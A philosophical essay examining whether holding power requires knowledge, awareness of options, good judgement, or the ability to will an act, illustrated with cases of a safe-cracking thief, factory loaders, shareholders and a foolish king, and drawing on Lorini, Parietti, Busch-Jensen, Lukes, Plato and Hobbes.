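| Notion | Definition | Applied to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Power to do a | □(Goalᵢ⟨i:a⟩⊤ → ⟨i:a⟩⊤) ∧ ◇⟨i:a⟩⊤ | He can dial 417, and whatever anyone else does, he will dial it if he intends to. He lacks this power if a guard can hold his wrist. |
| Opportunity to achieve φ by a | ◇([i:a]φ ∧ ⟨i:a⟩⊤) ∧ ¬□Xφ | He can dial 417, which would leave the safe open, and the safe will not be open whatever everyone does. He has this opportunity without knowing the number. |
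| Power of achieving φ by a | ◇Kᵢ([i:a]φ ∧ ⟨i:a⟩⊤) ∧ Kᵢ¬□Xφ | He can dial 417 while correctly believing that he is dialling it and that this will leave the safe open. He also correctly believes that the safe is not bound to open anyway. He lacks this power until he learns the number. |
| Power of achieving φ | ◇KᵢDoesᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ¬□Xφ | The same, without naming the act: he can act so as to correctly believe that he is getting the safe open, and he correctly believes that it is not bound to open anyway. |
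| Exercise of that power | Power(i,a,φ) ∧ ⟨i:a⟩⊤ | He has the power of opening the safe by dialling 417, and he dials it. |
| Effective power | Power(i,a,φ) ∧ Kᵢ□([i:a]⊥ → ¬Xφ) | He also correctly believes that the safe will stay shut unless he dials 417. |
| Positive power over j | Power(i, Goalⱼ⟨j:a⟩⊤) | He has the power of making the manager intend to dial 417, perhaps by threatening her. |
| Negative power over j | Power(i, Goalⱼ[j:a]⊥) | He has the power of making her intend not to dial it. |
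| Indirect power through j | Power(i, Doesⱼφ) | He has the power of getting her to open the safe. |

By these definitions, a thief who opens the safe by dialing 417 as a blind guess had the power to dial and the opportunity to open the safe, but not the power to open it. A thief who doesn't know the number may still have indirect power through the manager, provided he correctly believes that a particular threat would make her open the safe.

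Lorini and colleagues take the requirement that an agent be aware of its opportunity from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and the sociologist Barry Barnes. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, distinguishes internal from external powers and analyses how what one agent can do gives it power over others. *Founding Autonomy* applies a similar distinction to resources. Knowledge and skills are internal resources, while external ones depend on matters such as access, competition and social norms. An agent that lacks a resource it needs depends on its environment or on other agents. The thief has access to the safe but doesn't know the number, so he depends on the manager, who does. If she knows that he depends on her, she can use threats or offers to influence him.

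It is less clear that power over people always requires correct belief. Suppose the thief has a frightening manner that he has never noticed, and the manager would open the safe if he merely asked. By the table's definition, he has no power over her because he does not believe that asking would work. By Lovett's definition, he does have power over her, as she would probably say herself, because the definition requires only that his trying would make her more likely to comply.

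The logic also requires less than knowledge in the ordinary sense, because a correct belief may be a lucky one. Suppose the thief was born on 17 April and is convinced, for no good reason, that his birthday opens every lock. This time he is right, so he satisfies the definition even though he is acting on a superstition. Only one of Weatherson's two remarks about Lupin applies to this thief, who has a method that would open the safe but would not be acting rationally if he used it. It seems best to say that he has the specific ability to open this safe but no general ability to open safes, since he will probably fail with the next one. Today, he is as much a threat to the bank's money as a thief who stole the number from the manager's diary.

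The definition requires the agent to believe that the outcome is not inevitable, which causes a different problem. Suppose a thief knows the combination to a safe but wrongly believes that a timer is about to open it anyway. Under the definition, this false belief deprives him of power. He may well not bother to dial, but he still knows how to open the safe.

### Powers that people discover

Lorini and colleagues prove that, in their logic, an agent has the power of achieving an outcome by some act if and only if it correctly believes that it has that power. Nobody can therefore have a power, in this sense, before believing that she has it. This conflicts with the way people often speak of discovering a power they had all along. For example, a woman who inherits her father's safe without the combination might find out years later that it is her own birthday, and say, "I could have opened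 it at any time."

A defender of the knowledge requirement can reply that the daughter discovered only a means to power. Her birthday was like a key under the doormat of a house she was locked out of. The key was within her reach for years, but she gained the power to get in only when she found it. Her remark is true in the non-epistemic sense, in which a stranger could also have opened the safe at any time.

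This reply is convincing for the safe, but it does not cover every discovery. Consider a hospital patient who believes that her right arm is still paralysed, although it has recovered. She knows that pulling the alarm cord beside her bed brings a nurse. One day she pulls it with her right arm without thinking, and the nurse comes. She already knew the means of calling the nurse, and has discovered that she was able to use it.

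The logic can partly accommodate this case, because the power to do an act does not require any belief about it, so the patient had the power to pull the cord all along. But the theorem implies that she lacked the power of bringing the nurse, because she did not believe she had it. That is hard to accept when she could pull the cord and knew what pulling it would do. The example of the safe gives us a reason to require that agents know which act would bring about the outcome, but not that they also believe they can perform it. A false belief about her arm might stop the patient from trying, but then she lacks the will to act, not knowledge of how to get a nurse.

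The next case is harder to classify. Suppose the loaders at a factory don't realize that the whole plant would stop within a day if they refused to load the trucks. The owner does realize it, and quietly pays them more than anyone else so that they will never be tempted to find out. His precaution suggests that they already have power over him, but he might instead fear the power they would gain by finding out.

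The loaders do seem closer to having power than the thief does, and the probabilities help to explain why. There are 999 wrong combinations and the thief has no reason to prefer the right one, while the loaders might refuse to work for many ordinary reasons and then see the plant stop. (Whether they must also think of refusing as an option, as Parietti's definition would require, is a further question.)

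### How far the two senses settle the matter

"Can" has more senses than the two Morriss distinguishes, so there is still something to argue about after we say that the thief can open the safe in one sense and cannot in the other. Kearl and Willard-Kyle, in *Epistemic cans*, adopt David Lewis's view that what a person can do is relative to a set of facts held fixed. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, which differ from an ape's, but not relative to a larger set that also included his lack of training.

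Kearl and Willard-Kyle apply this view to knowledge. Albert is in a windowless study while it rains outside. He cannot know that it is raining if we hold his present evidence fixed, but he can if we hold fixed only that he is somewhere in his house, because he could go and look out of a window. They think neither set of facts is privileged.

Now suppose the safe's combination is written on a card in the manager's unlocked desk. The thief is physically able to open the safe, but he cannot do so with what he now believes, because he doesn't know the combination. If he has ten minutes to search the desk, he can find the card and open the safe. Epistemic ability therefore has a stricter version, which counts only what an agent already knows, and a looser one, which also counts what it could find out in time.

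Kearl and Willard-Kyle deny that this makes every dispute about such abilities merely verbal. People may still disagree about which abilities matter to their interests and needs, much as philosophers of free will disagree about which abilities matter for moral responsibility. Suppose a guard watches the theft on a screen. One of twenty unmarked buttons on her desk would lock the vault, and she could find out which by checking the manual in her drawer, but she never opens the manual. Everyone can agree that she was able to press the right button, that she did not know which it was, and that she could have found out in a minute. They may still disagree about whether she had the power to stop the theft, and the answer affects whether we should blame her.

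The looser version seems right for blame, as it did for the shareholder who threw her papers away unread. The guard would have a good excuse if the only copy of the manual were in another city. The stricter version suits the thief's planning, because he cannot plan to use a card he has never heard of. Neither blame nor planning supports the non-epistemic sense on its own, since that sense would give the guard the power to stop the theft even if no manual existed.

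On either version of epistemic ability, the prime minister did not have the power to halve unemployment, because she had no reliable way to find out which decision would do it. If exercising a power requires holding it, she did not exercise power over unemployment when she halved it, and Abizadeh's linkage test needs a further condition about what the agent knew or could have found out. She would still have plenty of power under that condition, because she knows how to dismiss a minister and call an election. Those powers are enough to distinguish her from a citizen who would have made the same lucky choice.

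## Must the agent see its options as options?

The loaders who could stop the factory by refusing to load its trucks might not know what a refusal would do, or they might know and never have thought of refusing. Suppose a flood once kept them all at home, and the factory stopped by evening. Every loader remembers this and knows that the factory stops when nobody loads. But they load the trucks every morning out of habit, and it has never occurred to any of them to turn up and refuse. If nothing prevents them from refusing, do they have the power to stop the factory?

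Parietti argues that people in this position do not hold power. The definition that Busch-Jensen adopts requires people both to have possibilities for effective action and to represent them "as such", which the loaders do not do. This requirement replaces the will in Weber's definition of power. Parietti thinks a person can be powerful without wanting to be or intending anything, as long as she knows what powers she has.

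### From "can" to possibility

Parietti objects that definitions of power that rely on the word "can" are circular. Replacing "can" with "has the capacity to" or "has the ability to" does not help, because these phrases express the same idea.

Some circular definitions are harmless. If a human being is a rational animal, then a rational animal is a human being, but the definition is still informative because it breaks the concept into parts. Definitions of power that use "can" instead pick out an instance of power, such as being able to dismiss the staff, and infer that whoever has it has power. The inference is sound, but it would not teach anyone what power is.

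Parietti concludes that power is the category of possibility, not a thing we might find and measure. A category in this sense is a concept with no content of its own that we need in order to think about a whole class of things. Horse power, the balance of power and the power of punishment all concern what is possible.

A critic could answer that this definition is still circular, since most people would explain "possible" as "what can happen". If Parietti may stop there because categories have no further definition, a defender of "ability" may stop one step earlier for the same reason. Circularity is therefore no reason to prefer this definition to its rivals. It is better than they are only if possibility explains something about power that ability does not.

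Parietti thinks the agent must see its options as options, because the opposite of possibility is necessity. Where only one thing can happen, nobody has power over it. The possibilities must also be open. When we say that a boy "has potential", we usually mean that he could, should and probably will become something in particular. A powerful person, by contrast, can set her own ends and pursue them.

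### Where necessity leaves no power

On this view, someone at the top of a hierarchy can have surprisingly little power. Parietti takes from Hannah Arendt the example of a totalitarian leader whose ideology explains everything as a necessary process. If the leader acted freely, against the logic of the ideology, the regime would soon collapse and he would lose his position. A perfected totalitarian regime would therefore combine the most domination with the least power, though Parietti allows that real ones probably need a little power to function. Likewise, neighbours who shun a woman for breaking a custom are not exercising power over her if they see shunning her as the only thing anyone could do.

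But suppose the leader orders the camps opened on Monday, and his rivals overthrow him on Friday. The prisoners are still free. He could not have freed them and kept his post, which severely limited his power but did not force him to keep the camps closed. To reach Parietti's verdict, we need a leader so fanatical that opening the camps cannot occur to him. We would then have to say that he has no power to release the prisoners, but that a more cynical man in his place would. If responsibility depends on power, his fanaticism would also excuse him for keeping them imprisoned.

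Busch-Jensen similarly distinguishes power from force. Force works by cause and effect, as an earthquake does, while power exists only where someone could act otherwise. A customer-service worker who refuses a refund may have no power because company policy leaves her no discretion. In Busch-Jensen's view, a mother who forces her protesting child into a car seat also acts as a force, because for that moment she treats the child as an object.

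These examples differ in who has run out of options. In the car, the child has none, but the mother knows she could wait ten minutes or stay at home. By Busch-Jensen's own definition she has power, and she is exercising it by force. He accepts that people often set causes in motion to pursue their possibilities, so he has little reason to treat her differently. Gilabert's objection to Forst, that physical force can be a direct form of power, applies here too, since the child's helplessness does not reduce the mother's control.

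The worker's case depends on what she means by "I can't give you a refund". She may mean that her screen has no refund button, in which case she cannot give one. She may mean that her manager would sack her for pressing the button, in which case giving the refund is still an option, though a bad one for her. Or she may have absorbed the policy so thoroughly that it never occurs to her to break it, although nobody would check. In that case she is like the loaders. Necessity does not limit what she could do, so we cannot use the contrast between power and necessity to decide whether she has the power to give the refund. We need a separate reason for requiring her to see that she could.

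### Reasons for requiring representation

One of Parietti's reasons comes from how we use the word "possibility". We say that an outcome is possible, as we say that it is probable, and we also say that a person has the possibility of doing something, as we say that she has the capacity. Possibility therefore has an objective and a subjective side, and Parietti thinks that a person's power must have both. Somebody who feels powerful when she has few options is deluded, and a person who cannot perceive her options has no power "in any meaningful sense", however powerful she looks from outside.

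In this argument, "subjective" first means that the possibility belongs to someone, and later means that she perceives it. "She had the possibility of appealing, but nobody told her" is an ordinary sentence, but it would be a contradiction if having a possibility included perceiving it.

Parietti also argues that understanding something as possible requires imagining things as different from how they are, which takes a fairly complex language. Even if that is right and a possibility must be thinkable, the person who thinks of it need not be the person who has it. The factory owner imagines the loaders' refusal vividly enough to pay them extra, even if the loaders themselves never think of refusing.

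A better argument starts from Parietti's remark that a society in which every action was an automatic response to a stimulus would have no room for power. If a power is two-way, something in the agent has to settle whether to use it. Suppose the owner cuts the loaders' pay. A loader who has thought of refusing may still load the trucks, but out of fear or because he thinks the cut is fair. A loader who has never thought of refusing loads them however angry he is, because nothing connects his anger with loading the trucks. What he wants does not affect whether the plant runs, so he does not control whether it runs.

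This argument supports a weaker requirement than the definition seems to impose. It seems enough that an option would occur to the agent if the agent had a reason to look for it. If the angry loader would think of refusing after an evening spent wondering how to hurt the owner, then what he wants can influence whether the plant runs after all, even though he hasn't thought of refusing yet. A prime minister may never have considered dismissing her fisheries minister, but she would consider it as soon as he embarrassed her, and she has the power to do it before then. Parietti's phrase about being "unable to perceive" one's possibilities fits this weaker requirement better than a requirement that people have already thought of them.

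### Must the options matter to the agent?

Busch-Jensen makes the definition more demanding by adding that the possibilities must be relevant to the person. He also says that an option she does not see as possible, relevant or achievable is not a possibility for her, even if it is "objectively present".

That last concession distinguishes a loader who realises that he could refuse from one who imagines that he could stop the plant by whistling. What the first loader realises was there before he realised it, and most people would call it a possibility. Busch-Jensen is still right that people cannot take account of options they have not thought of, but this does not show that the options do not exist.

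The relevance condition needs a separate test. Busch-Jensen's example is that it is pointless to advise a single parent with several jobs to cook healthy meals from scratch every day. But a parent who gets home at ten has no time to cook, so the possibility is not effective, and she already lacks the power under Parietti's definition. Suppose instead that she has free evenings and a full larder, but would rather play with her children. She can cook and knows that she can, but cooking doesn't matter to her. It would be strange to say that she lacks the power to cook just because she has no interest in using it.

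Power over other people shows this even more clearly. Suppose a clerk in a pensions office can delete any record on the system. One record belongs to a man in another city, and deleting it would mean nothing to her. Then she learns that he is the driver who killed her dog. She now has a motive to delete his record, but her access to it has not changed. She already had power over his pension, and if he had wanted a list of everyone who did, it should have included her from the start.

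The case for counting only relevant possibilities is stronger when we compare how much power people have. A prisoner who may paint his cell in any of forty colours has more options than one who may only choose whether to see a lawyer, but nobody would call him more powerful. Busch-Jensen is right that the quality of people's possibilities matters more than their number. But it is risky to judge quality only by what people now care about. In Busch-Jensen's other example, someone has learned to think that education is "not for me". If the law then bars her from every school, it removes no possibility that was relevant to her, so by the revised definition it has not reduced her power. Yet she will find every school closed to her if she ever changes her mind.

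### People who have learned not to see an alternative

Lukes had such people in mind when he proposed a third dimension of power in 1974. He argued that, besides winning votes and keeping complaints off the agenda, people can protect their position by shaping what others want and believe so that they never form a complaint. Busch-Jensen illustrates this with the public relations campaigns that fossil fuel companies used to create doubt about climate science, since people who doubt that there is a problem will not demand a remedy.

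Suppose the factory owner's family has run the town's school and newspaper for three generations. Children learn that loading is a duty to the town, just as parents have a duty to feed their baby. The loaders know the plant would stop without them, but they don't see stopping it as something a person might do. Has the family taken away the loaders' power, or only kept them from seeing it?

If the loaders lack the power, it is easy to say what the family has done wrong, because it has deprived them of something. The loaders also cannot be at fault for failing to use that power. An organiser who wants them to resist must first change how they see their work, which helps to create their power.

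If the loaders already hold the power, the organiser only has to point it out. They can begin to resist without first acquiring money, votes or weapons. This view also explains why the family takes such trouble over the school, since the family already has something to fear. But it may seem to blame the loaders for their own subjection. The philosopher Amy Allen made a related criticism of Forst's theory, which Gilabert discusses. She thought the theory tended towards the cliché that nobody can oppress you without your permission.

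Gilabert replies that we should notice power wherever it exists, without exaggerating it. Oppressed people can often ask themselves whether, how and when they might resist, and it would be condescending to talk as if they should not. They may reasonably conclude that the odds are against them for now. This reply works well for loaders who have asked the question, but the family's school exists to prevent them from asking it. Gilabert also endorses Kant's view that people can challenge any norm as long as they can still reason. This view implies that the loaders have a general ability to question customs, but not that they are able to question this one this morning.

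Whether people who have never thought of refusing to work have the power to do so should depend on how much it would take for them to see that alternative. If overhearing a joke about strikes would give them the idea, they already have the power and have not noticed it. If they would react to any suggestion of refusing as if they had been asked to starve a baby, refusing is not yet a real option for them, and they would have to acquire the power slowly. There will be many cases in between.

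Parietti adds that the spread of knowledge and ideology in a society is arguably an external fact about people's circumstances rather than a matter of their own perception. On that view, the school keeps the loaders at work much as a fence would. Their case would then give no special support to the representation condition, because a theory that considered only external obstacles could also conclude that the loaders lacked power.

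Observers can also find it hard to tell whether people see an alternative. The political scientist James Scott, drawing on studies of slavery, serfdom and caste, argued that subordinate people often act contented in front of their masters and express their dissent where the masters cannot hear it. Loaders who behaved this way would know that they could refuse, and would be waiting for a safer time. An observer who mistook their politeness for a sign of indoctrination and applied Parietti's definition would wrongly conclude that they had no power.

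Lukes thinks that power of this kind can be hidden even from those who have it. The present owner may believe he is simply paying for a good school, without realising that it keeps the loaders docile. By Parietti's definition, he has the power to fund the school or close it, but not the power to keep the loaders docile, because he does not represent that as something he could do or stop doing. Because Parietti separates domination from power, he could still say that the owner dominates them. The weaker requirement gives a more natural result. If the owner would soon work out what the school was doing for him once the loaders grew restless, he already has power over what they believe.

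### Conscious and unconscious options

An agent might also see an option without being conscious of it. Gilabert defines power by voluntary control but adds that the choices and intentions involved need not be conscious, so people may wield power unconsciously. Busch-Jensen argues that we cannot understand power without considering the first-person perspectives of those involved. These claims seem to conflict only because "being aware of an option" can mean either having a conscious experience of considering it or having information about it that guides what one does.

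Suppose the head of a committee dislikes a proposal. When its supporters speak, her smile fades, and they lose heart and trail off. She would sincerely deny that she was doing anything. But her smile fades only when she wants a proposal to fail, and it doesn't fade for speakers who are too thick-skinned to notice. So what she does depends on what she wants and on what it would achieve. The thief with the frightening manner, by contrast, glowers at everyone in the same way, whatever he wants from them. His glower affects people, but he doesn't use information about those effects to guide it. We can reasonably say that the head of the committee exercises power over the meeting, and that the thief doesn't exercise power over anyone when he merely glowers.

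The argument from control therefore supports a requirement of guidance, which unconscious information can meet. Not every kind of guidance is enough, since a thermostat also has information that turns the heating on and off, but it has no aims that could change and lead it to use the heating differently. The head of the committee does have such aims. If she came to support the proposal, she would stop smiling at its opponents instead of its supporters.

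Parietti's argument requires more than guidance. To represent a possibility "as such", the agent must represent something that is not the case as something it could bring about. This requirement concerns what the agent represents, not what it experiences. Parietti does say that people have power in relation to a social norm only when they can take a reflective stance towards it, and reflection is usually conscious. But people can discover an option before they reflect on it. A tenant who has always bowed to her landlord may one day walk past him without bowing, and only afterwards realise that she had stopped believing she must.

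Busch-Jensen's appeal to the first-person view is mainly about how to study power. An observer who lists a person's options without asking how her situation looks to her will include some she has never considered and miss what the others mean to her. This is a good reason to require that the information be the agent's own and bear on the agent's concerns. Busch-Jensen does not argue that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, which would be needed to show that the agent must also have experiences. As far as these arguments go, a being without experience, which an AI system may be, could still see its options in the sense that power requires.

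Being aware of what they do does affect how much power people have. The head of the committee cannot plan to use her smile at next month's budget meeting, teach the trick to an ally, or decide that it is unfair and give it up, because she doesn't know that she does it. If a colleague points it out, she can do all three, and we can reasonably blame her the next time her smile makes a speaker trail off.

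## Must the agent be able to judge what serves its goals?

The shareholder who voted for the merger that made her shares worthless had noticed the split, knew how to block the merger, and saw blocking it as an option. But she misjudged how the merger would affect her. Did she have power when she voted, or was she only in a position to ruin herself?

An argument for the harsher answer goes back to Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates tells Polus, a young admirer of rhetoric, that tyrants have almost no power.

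### Why Socrates thinks tyrants lack power

Polus envies successful orators because, like tyrants, they can kill, rob or exile anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have less power than anyone else in their cities. His argument has three premises:

1. Power is good for the person who holds it.
2. People want what is really good for them, which may not be what seems best to them.
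3. Tyrants don't understand what is good for them, so they do what seems best to them and miss what they want.

Socrates reasons that if power is good for its holder, it must be the ability to do what one wants, not just what seems best, because a fool who does what seems best to him may come to harm. He concludes that tyrants have no great power, because they do not do what they want.

Socrates argues that people can do what seems best to them without doing what they want. Nobody wants to drink unpleasant medicine or risk a sea voyage, he points out, but patients drink the medicine for health and merchants make the voyage for wealth. Likewise, a tyrant exiles a rival because he expects to benefit. If the exile turns out to harm the tyrant, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.

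Socrates then imagines walking into a crowded square with a dagger under his arm and announcing that he has become a tyrant, because he can kill anyone he thinks should die. Polus denies that this is great power, because Socrates would certainly be punished. Socrates takes this as an admission that power is great only when it benefits its holder.

Polus conceded more than he needed to. He could have said that a man with a dagger can kill someone in the square but can't go free afterward, while a tyrant can. He would then have been comparing what the two men can bring about, without saying whether any of it is good for them.

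### Which premise to reject

Polus could have denied that power is always good for its holder. Power may be like money in this way, since a man who inherits a fortune and drinks himself to death was still rich. Brown and Shaw (2024), in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, note that Plato elsewhere treats even health and wealth as harmful when people use them foolishly. But Polus cannot easily say the same of power, because he admires oratory for the power it gives people to live well.

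Brown and Shaw suggest that Socrates can use "power" in two senses. The first is the ability to do what seems best and to get things, such as wealth, that are good only in the right hands. The second is the ability to get what one wants, in Socrates's demanding sense of wanting. If they are right, the tyrant has plenty of the first kind of power, which is the kind that matters to his victims, but little of the second, which is the kind worth having.

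A reader could also deny that everyone wants what is really good for them. The merchant wants wealth because it seems good to him, and many readers think Socrates infers without justification that the merchant wants what is in fact good for him. Brown and Shaw defend this step by taking wants to be reflective desires, the ones a person would keep after making all her attitudes consistent. We treat beliefs similarly. If a friend scorns a colleague he has cherished for years, we may tell him that he doesn't really think that, because the rest of what he thinks would lead him to take it back.

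Socrates expects everyone to find, on reflection, that they want to live well and that they cannot do so unjustly. He bases this on the people he has questioned, and Brown and Shaw grant that he could be wrong, since he has not questioned everyone. A tyrant might remain cruel and consistent however often Socrates questioned him, and that tyrant would be getting what he wanted.

Polus disputes the claim that tyrants fail to get what is good for them. His example is Archelaus, ruler of Macedonia. Polus says Archelaus murdered his uncle, his cousin and a seven-year-old brother to secure the throne, and is very happy. Socrates replies that Archelaus is miserable if he is wicked. The premise about tyrants therefore depends on a claim about justice, that doing wrong is the worst thing that can happen to a person. Anyone who doubts this may think that Archelaus judged correctly what was good for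 him.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step. The premises show that tyrants *do* not get what they want, but power concerns what they *can* get, and confusing the two is the exercise fallacy. Brown and Shaw explain that tyrants do worst by Socrates's standard because they can escape punishment, and fear of punishment keeps most people from serious injustice. This explains why tyrants go wrong more often than other people, but it does not show that they are less able to go right, since a tyrant could still pardon his rival, for example.

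Socrates could fill the gap by saying that the tyrant can't get what he wants because he doesn't know which way of ruling would be good for him, just as the thief can't open the safe because he doesn't know the combination. That is plausible, but it shows only that the tyrant lacks the power to live well. He still knows how to exile a rival and has the power to do it.

Under Thomas Hobbes's definition of power in *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, an agent can hold power without being able to judge what serves its goals. Hobbes defines a man's power as his means of obtaining some "apparent" good, which need only appear good to him, so an army is power even when a fool commands it. Hobbes also lists prudence as a natural power, beside strength and eloquence, so a prudent person has more power than an otherwise similar fool.

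Hobbes also compared power to a heavy body that moves faster the further it travels. People use their natural powers to gain riches, reputation and friends, and use these to gain more. On this view, a ruler with poor judgement may lose little power at first but a great deal over twenty years.

### Three ways for a choice to go wrong

Suppose a neighbouring ruler insults a king at a wedding. The king has a large army and wants revenge, so he burns three of the neighbour's towns. He has also hoped for twenty years to leave his daughter a full treasury and a secure throne, and the war deprives her of both. Socrates would add that the war was unjust, and so would have been bad for the king even if he had won it with little loss.

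The war gave the king his revenge, so it was a success by the standard of his present wants. It was a disaster by the standard of his considered goals, the ones he keeps when he is calm and has thought about how they fit together. If Socrates is right about justice, it also went against his real interests, which are whatever is in fact good for him.

A power-holder needs very little judgement to serve its present wants. The king only had to see that burning the towns would hurt the man who had insulted him, and a small child who hides her brother's shoe makes a similar judgement. Judging what serves one's considered goals is harder, and many people who plainly hold power are bad at it. The king would have had to remember his daughter while he was angry, foresee what he would lose in a war, and weigh that loss against his revenge.

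Knowing one's real interests is harder still, and philosophers have never agreed about what they are. If power required this knowledge, we could not say who held power until we settled what makes a life good. Brown and Shaw's Socrates would reply that considered goals and real interests coincide once a person's goals are fully consistent. But hardly anyone's goals are fully consistent, so hardly anyone would have power. The king's neighbours would then need another word for what he has.

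Lukes also distinguished people's actual preferences from what they would prefer if they were free to choose, but he was writing about the people subject to power. The distinction allows a critic to say that a ruler harms subjects who have no complaints, but it gives no reason to think that the ruler must know his own interests.

### Evaluation and appreciation

The sister who voted for the merger failed at evaluation. But she could have stopped the merger, and would have voted no if she had wanted it stopped, so she passes Abizadeh's welcome test for that outcome. She does not pass it for protecting her savings. She did want to protect them, and that was why she voted for the merger that wiped them out. She had power over whether the merger happened, but her mistake deprived her of power over what became of her money. (If the company's letter had explained the danger and she had only skimmed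 it, we might say that she had both, because she could have found out in time.)

The sister who spent the week looking for a lawyer evaluated the merger correctly, but she had a failure of appreciation, which affected her power more directly. The merger went ahead even though she wanted to stop it and had the vote to do so.

Appreciating an option takes more than knowing that it is available. A shareholder might know that she can vote no to a merger, just as she knows that she can stand on her chair, without seeing that voting no is a way to save her money. Or she might see that her vote could stop the merger but misjudge the moment. For example, she might decide to defy her brother only once and wait for something more important, although her shares will never decide anything again after the merger. Similarly, a beginner at chess may know that a queen is worth more than a knight but not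 notice a chance to take the queen on this move.

These cases suggest that we have more reason to require appreciation than good evaluation. An agent who misjudges what an outcome is worth may still control it, though she may use that control badly. But if she cannot see when to use her means, she does not control the outcome, because wanting it would not lead her to bring it about.

As with the loaders, it matters how easily she could come to see the point. If the partner only had to say "You have a vote, you know", she had the power and didn't use it. If she would keep asking about lawyers no matter how often he said it, her shares are no use to her for this purpose.

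### The chimpanzee with a computer

Boudon and Bourricaud write in *Critical Dictionary of Sociology* that a chimpanzee gains no power over us or over other chimpanzees when we give it a computer. They conclude that power requires both resources and the ability to use them. Using a resource takes a plan and at least a little information about the conditions and consequences of its use.

The chimpanzee in this example can't operate the computer, doesn't know what computers do, and has no goal that a spreadsheet would serve. We can change the example to find out which of these matters. Suppose the chimpanzee learns that pressing one key opens a food store. It now has the power to get food with the computer, though it knows nothing else about the machine. Or suppose it finds that banging the computer on the ground frightens its rivals away. Then the gift has increased its power over other chimpanzees.

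So the example does support requiring a plan of use, but the plan can be very simple.

The four-year-old shareholder is an intermediate case between the chimpanzee and the veteran investor. Suppose she hears that the merger will close the office where her favourite cat lives, and someone explains that she can stop the merger by raising her hand. If she understands this and raises her hand to save the cat, she has used a power to stop the merger. But she can't use her shares to get rich, as the investor could, because she has no idea which proposals would make money. The investor can therefore obtain many more outcomes with the same shares.

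### Power as being able to meet one's goals

In psychology, *On power and empowerment* (Pratto, 2015) makes goals central to the definition of power. Pratto objects to defining power as a relation between people, partly because we could not then compare people who have no relationship. The Aztec emperor Montezuma could hire an army, while a psychologist alive today can fly in an aeroplane and listen to Mozart. Neither has any influence over the other, so we could not use a relational definition to compare their power.

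Pratto considers a person empowered when she can fulfil her goals. How far she can do so depends on her capacities and surroundings together. A skilled stonemason cannot build a wall without stones. If the only stones are too heavy, he can become stronger or break them into smaller pieces. Pratto distinguishes power from agency, the ability to act, which she thinks everyone has equally. For example, a starving person still makes choices but has few good ones.

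This account does not make judgement a separate requirement. But Pratto says people meet their needs partly by knowing what those needs are and working out how to use what their surroundings offer. A mason who cannot tell sound stone from crumbling stone may be as badly off as one with weak arms. Judgement would then be one capacity among others, and a person with less of it would usually have less power, much as Hobbes thought.

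It is less clear which goals count. Pratto treats survival as the most basic goal of all living things and proposes well-being as the standard for measuring power. Suppose a prisoner refuses food until the government releases her friends, and the government gives in. She has achieved the goal she cared about most, but endangered her life to do it. Pratto criticises definitions of power based on people's interests by asking who decides what those interests are. The hunger striker could ask the same about well-being. Pratto's standard works better for the people she is mainly concerned with, who lack food or safety and have not chosen to go without.

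Measuring power by the goals people actually have raises a different problem, because people could then gain power by wanting less. A prisoner who has learned to want only his daily soup gets everything he wants, but he still lacks power because he could not get out if he wanted to.

### A fool with an army

The king who burned three towns over an insult is foolish, but his neighbours are right to think him powerful. They may even fear him more than they would a wiser king, because they cannot rely on good sense to restrain him. His stupidity should not excuse him for burning the towns, just as carelessness does not excuse the shareholder who threw her papers away.

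Busch-Jensen, who counts only possibilities relevant to the person, comes closer to Socrates. He argues that even the most forceful acts of a supposedly powerful person may express powerlessness. This is partly true if, say, the king went to war because he could think of no other way to keep his generals loyal. He may then have had little power over his generals, but he still had the power to burn the towns.

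Bad judgement, then, usually affects how people use their power, not whether they hold it. But the king must have some judgement. Suppose he has a fever and mutters the names of towns, and his generals take each name for an order and burn the town. He is as likely to name a town he wants to spare as any other. His words still have terrible effects, but while the fever lasts he has no more power over the towns than dice would have if the generals rolled them instead. When he recovers, he can again get what he wants from the army, however foolish his wants are.

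A healthy king can also misjudge so regularly that he loses power over a particular outcome. In Abizadeh's example, a master whose actions always backfired regained this kind of power by learning what effects his actions had, though he became no wiser about what to want.

To hold power, an agent therefore seems to need, at minimum, to prefer some outcomes to others and to be able to tell, better than chance, which of its available means would bring about the ones it prefers. Its preferences need not be wise, consistent or good for it. How much judgement this takes depends on the outcome. The king needs very little judgement to burn a town, but to leave his daughter a secure throne he would have to understand taxes, allies and his own temper.

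## Does an agent that cannot bring itself to act lack the power?

Unlike the foolish king, the shareholder who cannot vote against her brother knows that voting no would stop a merger that would ruin her, and she intends to do it. But with her brother across the table, she votes yes. He has not threatened her, and she is physically able to say no. Did she have the power to block the merger?

She has a *volitional inability*, meaning that she cannot form the will to do something she would succeed in doing if she tried. Whether this deprives her of power depends on what ability requires. According to the best-known theory of ability, she could have voted no.

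### What she would do if she tried

David Hume explained liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines, and thought that everybody had it except prisoners in chains. Many later philosophers explained ability in a similar way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities (revised 2025) calls the conditional analysis. In its simplest form, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Other versions replace trying with choosing or wanting.

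The analysis gives the right answer in most ordinary cases. If she tried, the sister would lift her pen but not the boardroom table. The analysis also explains ability without using the word "can", so it avoids the circularity that Parietti found in definitions of power.

The analysis works less well for people who try and fail. A good golfer who misses an easy putt did try, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. But she is surely able to hole putts like that. A defender can reply that the analysis concerns only specific ability, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but kept her general ability.

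This reply does not help with an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to these, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one".

To apply the analysis, we have to imagine the man choosing a red sweet. But a man who can make that choice has already overcome his aversion, so what he would do is little evidence of what the man can do now, while he still has it. In the same way, a sister who tried to say no would already have stopped being afraid to oppose her brother.

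Several philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Donald Davidson pointed out that a person may be unable to choose or try. He asked instead what she would do if she had desires and beliefs that made the act rational. But a strong enough aversion could prevent her from having the desire, too. In 2017, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person can do something if trying to perform some "practically available" action would result in her doing it. They did not explain what makes an action practically available, which we need to know to settle the case of the red sweets.

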